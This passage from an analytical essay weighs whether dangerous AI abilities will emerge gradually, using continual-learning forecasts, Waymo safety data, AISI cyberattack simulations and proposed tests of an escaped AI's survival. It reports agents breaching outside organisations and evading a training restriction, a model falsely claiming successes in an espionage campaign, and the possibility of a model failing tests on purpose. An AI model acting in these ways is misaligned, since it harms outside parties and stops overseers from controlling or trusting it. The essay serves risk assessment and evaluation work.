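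Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents Engram, a new company that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the team's company as well as an employee of several years does. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, also from Sequoia, features another new company, Oak Lab, whose co-founder Rich Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and both pages describe what the founders hope to build, but the pages show that investors and prominent researchers consider the problem worth working on, as Christiano's argument for gradual progress requires.

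At the end of May 2026, Lampinen wrote that most AI systems still did not learn continually, and that a model would not remember an earlier conversation unless it had kept notes. By then, most chat products had some form of written memory. Douglas's and Patel's predictions both cover all of 2026, so neither deadline had passed by early October.

A product with "continual learning" in its name would fulfil Patel's forecast but would not show how well the system learns. A company might use that name for better notes, separate weights for each customer, or frequent retraining for all customers. If a model's weights keep changing, tests done before its release also become less informative. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for such a model. The model could improve months after release, in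 one customer's copy, without any announcement from the developer.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Patel's example of a video editor suggests a better test of continual learning than any announcement. An AI would work at one company for six months and receive feedback, and then it and a fresh copy would be given the same new assignments. The difference between their results would measure what the first copy had learned. If new human editors improve from 50 to 90 on the company's ratings in that time and the AI improves from 50 to 54, the AI has learned a tenth as much as they have.

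The gradualists would be right about this skill if successive systems gained 4, 9, 17 and then 30 points over several years, with customers paying more at each stage. If the same four systems appeared within six months, Patel would be right that bad versions come first, but Kokotajlo would be right about the speed. A cheap product that went straight from 4 points to 40, after years of heavy spending by several companies, would be strong evidence for a sudden arrival.

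Testers could repeat the assignments after deleting the AI's notes. If a system with frozen weights gained 40 points from its notes alone, Lambert would be right that developers could achieve this without a new way to change the weights. If the system kept its gains without the notes and learned each new kind of job faster than the last, it would have the cumulative learning that Lampinen finds missing.

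The same companies could record how much of the editor's job the AI can do alone. If an AI that learns as well as a person still needs somebody to deal with clients or notice obvious mistakes, continual learning was not the last missing skill. If the share it can do rises roughly in step with its learning score, learning is a limiting factor. If the share stays near zero until the AI learns almost as well as a person, and then jumps to nearly the whole job, learning is a gate for video editing, though the threshold for surviving an escape could be different.

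## Whether partial versions of the danger appear first

AI Impacts suggested that by the time self-driving cars were safe enough to drive alone, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Unlike the forecasts about continual learning, this can now be tested, because the cars have driven far enough. They do seem to be better than people at it, though how much better is disputed, and they have reached the roads very slowly.

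### Bicycles and driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes a running comparison of its cars' injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
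|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

This looks like the uneven profile AI Impacts had in mind. Waymo's cars had about a seventh of the expected injury crashes with cyclists and a twenty-seventh of the expected injury crashes at intersections, but about half of the expected front-to-rear injury crashes. The front-to-rear figure probably reflects other people's driving, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

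Waymo made this comparison itself. Its crash counts come from public reports that federal rules require, but Waymo chose the method for estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had. The estimate accounts for the busy streets where its taxis often drive and for injury crashes not reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper that used the same methods, found that the reductions for cyclists and pedestrians were already statistically significant after 56.7 million miles.

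An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), was less clear about bicycles. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. The researchers read hundreds of incident reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often.

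For cyclists, however, there was no detectable benefit. Waymo's cars had three such crashes in about 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about two and a half. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anything from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

The two studies also give different rates for how often human drivers hit cyclists, and the size of Waymo's improvement depends heavily on which rate is used. Waymo's estimate works out at 0.24 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 0.05 police-reported crashes of any severity. At the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes over all 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's nine would be only about a third fewer. The lower rate is probably too low for Waymo's streets, because it averages over whole urban areas and leaves out unreported crashes.

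Nobody could have measured the surplus when the cars first drove without a human driver. In 2020 they covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix, and even at Waymo's higher rate, human drivers would have had only about 0.02 injury crashes with cyclists over those miles. A limited release quickly shows how often a system gets stuck or confused, but takes much longer to show how well it handles rare events.

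Overall road safety has not suddenly improved. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, followed by a limited service in Austin in 2024. During the period Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers in those areas drove about 4,400 miles for every mile Waymo drove.

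By March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. Waymo's figures suggest 82% fewer injury crashes over those miles, which would lower the national total by about 0.005%. Even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to reach half of all driving. AI Impacts raised only the possibility that bicycle safety would jump once self-driving cars became common. The cars are still too rare to show whether it will, but growth at that pace would spread the gain over many years.

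Driverless cars have spread slowly partly because companies expand city by city, and also because they must build or buy every car, which limits how fast a fleet can grow. A developer can release new software worldwide in a day, on computers people already own, so driverless cars are a poor guide to how fast a dangerous AI skill could spread.

People could also learn from smaller accidents during the slow rollout. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. Gradualists expect that other kinds of AI will also do serious but limited harm while they are still incomplete, and that this will serve as a warning.

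### What a person can lend

Millions of people already use cars that do some of the driving but need a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver is a stand-in, meaning a person, tool or program that supplies a skill the AI system lacks. IIHS warns that monitoring the car is so monotonous that drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A stand-in may therefore supply less of a skill than the design assumes.

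The Cochrane study that Mollick described in One Useful Thing is a more successful case. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system around language models and compared it with graduate-level researchers. The system missed about three of every 100 relevant studies, while the researchers missed about 18. It extracted data from papers with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. It was very slightly worse at rejecting irrelevant studies. For the twelve Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64.

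People may have done more of the work than Mollick's summary suggests. According to the study's revised abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy between the system's results and the originals. The first version of the abstract described a system that covered everything from the initial search to the analysis, while the revised one describes automating three of the most laborious tasks. The revised abstract also leaves out the claim that the system did 12 years of work in two days, and it doesn't give how many hours people spent checking.

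Still, the study showed the system's strengths when the system could not email an author or open a supplementary file. Its readers have known since June 2025 that AI could screen medical studies better than people. A later system that can send its own emails will save reviewers some effort, but it won't shock them.

Human help has similarly revealed a dangerous combination. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Human operators chose the targets and made a few key decisions, such as whether to move on to the next stage. Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so the operators also needed to check its results.

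The account comes from the company whose product the spies used, and outsiders can't verify the percentages. If the account is roughly right, people saw a partial version of an automated attacker before they saw a complete one. Like Cao and colleagues, the spies had no reason to wait for an AI that needed no help. For crimes that people want to commit, this supports the gradualists, because criminals will supply a missing skill themselves if the rest of the system is useful enough.

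Sometimes the person using an AI can't supply the ability it lacks. In 2026, Hong and colleagues (not the Hong who tested models at Epoch) reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The AI could explain the work, but the novices had to do it themselves. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

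Those percentages are about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, chance could have hidden an improvement of six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. The novices with AI also did slightly better on four of the five separate procedures, though these differences could have been luck. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill the novices lacked, or about the stronger models released since.

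Whether a person can supply a skill that an AI lacks depends partly on how often the AI needs it and whether the AI can wait. An AI can pause while a spy chooses the next target or a reviewer emails an author, but an AI driving a car can't pause for help when a cyclist swerves in front of it.

Earlier attacks may also fail to prepare people for the scale of later ones. Suppose an attack on one organisation requires five human decisions of ten minutes each. An operator could attack thirty organisations in 25 hours, but 30,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. If the AI learned to make those decisions itself, each attack might be no better than before, but one person could launch a thousand times as many. People would have learned from the earlier campaigns how skilled the attacks were, but they would have had no experience of so many at once.

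Human help also can't make up for an AI's inability to act independently. An attack that depends on a human operator can end if the operator gets frightened or the police arrest them. The espionage campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would start such an attack by itself, or could keep itself running after its developer cut off access. The danger from people who misuse AI may appear gradually while the danger from an escaped system remains largely untested.

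### Half of a simulated attack

Tests can reveal a partial ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts.

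Counting only completed attacks gives zero for every model before Mythos Preview and 30% for Mythos Preview, but the step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which older models such as GPT-4o get stuck early however much computing they use, while the newest ones keep getting further.

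A rough calculation shows how much warning 16 steps could have given. Suppose that all the steps are equally hard and that the first failure ends an attempt. An average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of about 95.4% per step:

chance of finishing = 0.954^32 ≈ 22%

A forecaster who knew only the average would have expected Opus 4.6 to finish about two attempts in ten. It finished none. That would happen by luck about one time in twelve, but the later steps may also be harder. The same calculation gives Mythos Preview a 46% chance of finishing, compared with the 30% AISI observed. The method overestimated both models' chances, but a forecaster using it would have correctly expected a complete attack soon.

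The warning was short, because Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before AISI tested Mythos Preview. The lower counts from earlier models gave people more warning, but only if they had tested those models with enough computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A test with a lower token limit would have produced a lower count and made the danger look further away.

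Tests of separate skills gave an earlier warning that a full attack might soon be possible, but they didn't show how reliably a model would complete one. AISI also measures how well models find and exploit individual weaknesses. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours each. Yet even a newer version of the model finished the 32-step attack in only six of ten attempts.

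Those separate skills also improved faster than earlier trends suggested. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI doesn't know whether their results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It has also nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough, so it can't measure how far ahead of the trend the two models were.

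A second simulation shows how a weak skill can hide a strong one. "Cooling Tower" involves an attack on an industrial control system, and the first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, on the ordinary computer network. By May, only weeks later, a newer version of the same model had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

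Neither simulation tests whether the model can avoid detection, which an actual attacker would need to do. They contain no defenders who fight back, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think that useful tests will probably now need active defenders, though such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Even a perfect score on all 32 steps gives no direct evidence about whether a model can hide from people, which could be the lagging skill.

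### Agents that broke out of their limits

In 2026, some AI agents caused trouble outside the tests they were supposed to stay in. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that it seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. METR did not describe a system trying to fund itself and survive.

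These were partial failures of the kind gradualists expect. The agents did real harm, but people contained them and could study what had happened. But OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, and a system better at surviving might have moved elsewhere by then. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. In September another of its agents got around a restriction during training, and OpenAI paused work again. The smaller accidents changed what the company did, but the first changes weren't enough to prevent another accident.

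### Supplying the missing skill on purpose

Testers can often supply a lagging skill themselves, rather than wait for it to improve, and measure what the system does with its other skills. AISI already does this to some extent. It told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the test measured what the model could do after getting in, regardless of whether it would choose to attack.

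For the escaped system, testers could build a simulated world where an AI must earn money, repair its software, hide and retain information. They could then repeat the test with a person or a program helping with one or two of those skills. The results below are invented.

| Help from the testers | How long model A survives | How long model B survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Memory | 40 days | 5 hours |
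| Hiding | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Memory and hiding | 45 days | 42 days |

Models A and B look equally harmless when they work alone. But A lacks only memory, so a good memory product could make it dangerous immediately, while B would also need to get much better at hiding. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-3, a better record of past reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra far more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer could base its precautions on the score with help. Suppose that stronger security takes nine months to install and that memory might go from barely useful to good enough in three. If the developer waits until model A survives for days without help, the security will be ready six months too late. Acting on the 40-day result would let it start while the model still fails within hours without help.

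Testers can also supply some missing skills that people can't supply in ordinary life. A person is too slow to make steering decisions for a fast computer driving a car, but testers can pause a simulator while the person decides. They can estimate the effect of scale by measuring one copy of a model and calculating what ten thousand would do, although this misses anything the copies might achieve by working together. They can also instruct a model to pursue a goal it might never choose itself. This shows what the model can do, but testers need a separate test of whether it is inclined to do it.

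Good helpers can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A person who is supposed to keep notes for model A may also notice that a customer is an investigator and steer the model away, so the helper supplies some skill at hiding as well as memory. Replacing the person with an ordinary file reduces this problem, but a file can't provide the practised judgment that better continual learning might bring. Running the test both ways would at least give a range of estimates.

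The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of skills. Testers could supply four skills in 16 different combinations, and ten skills in 1,024. They would have to pick the most plausible combinations, and could miss the dangerous one.

A harder problem is that testers can only supply a skill they know is missing. Even OpenAI's staff did not realise at first that Sol was playing the ARC-AGI-3 games without its earlier reasoning. If a model still fails after testers give it every kind of help they can think of, they can't tell whether it is years from being dangerous or lacks only some small thing that a programmer will add next month for an unrelated reason.

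A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model survives for 40 days with help, testers know that its other skills are good enough for that simulated world. A failure shows only that something stopped the model on that attempt, with that amount of computing and kind of help. A model might also fail deliberately if it could tell that success would lead people to restrict it. Testers can learn more from a failure if they record where it happened and start the next attempt just beyond that point. In Cooling Tower, they could have started the model at the industrial equipment to find out whether it could carry out the attack.

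This kind of testing is also risky because testers who supply the last missing skill create the complete dangerous combination for as long as the test lasts. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were supposed to be confined to tests, so a laboratory would need much more reliable isolation before it gave model A its memory.
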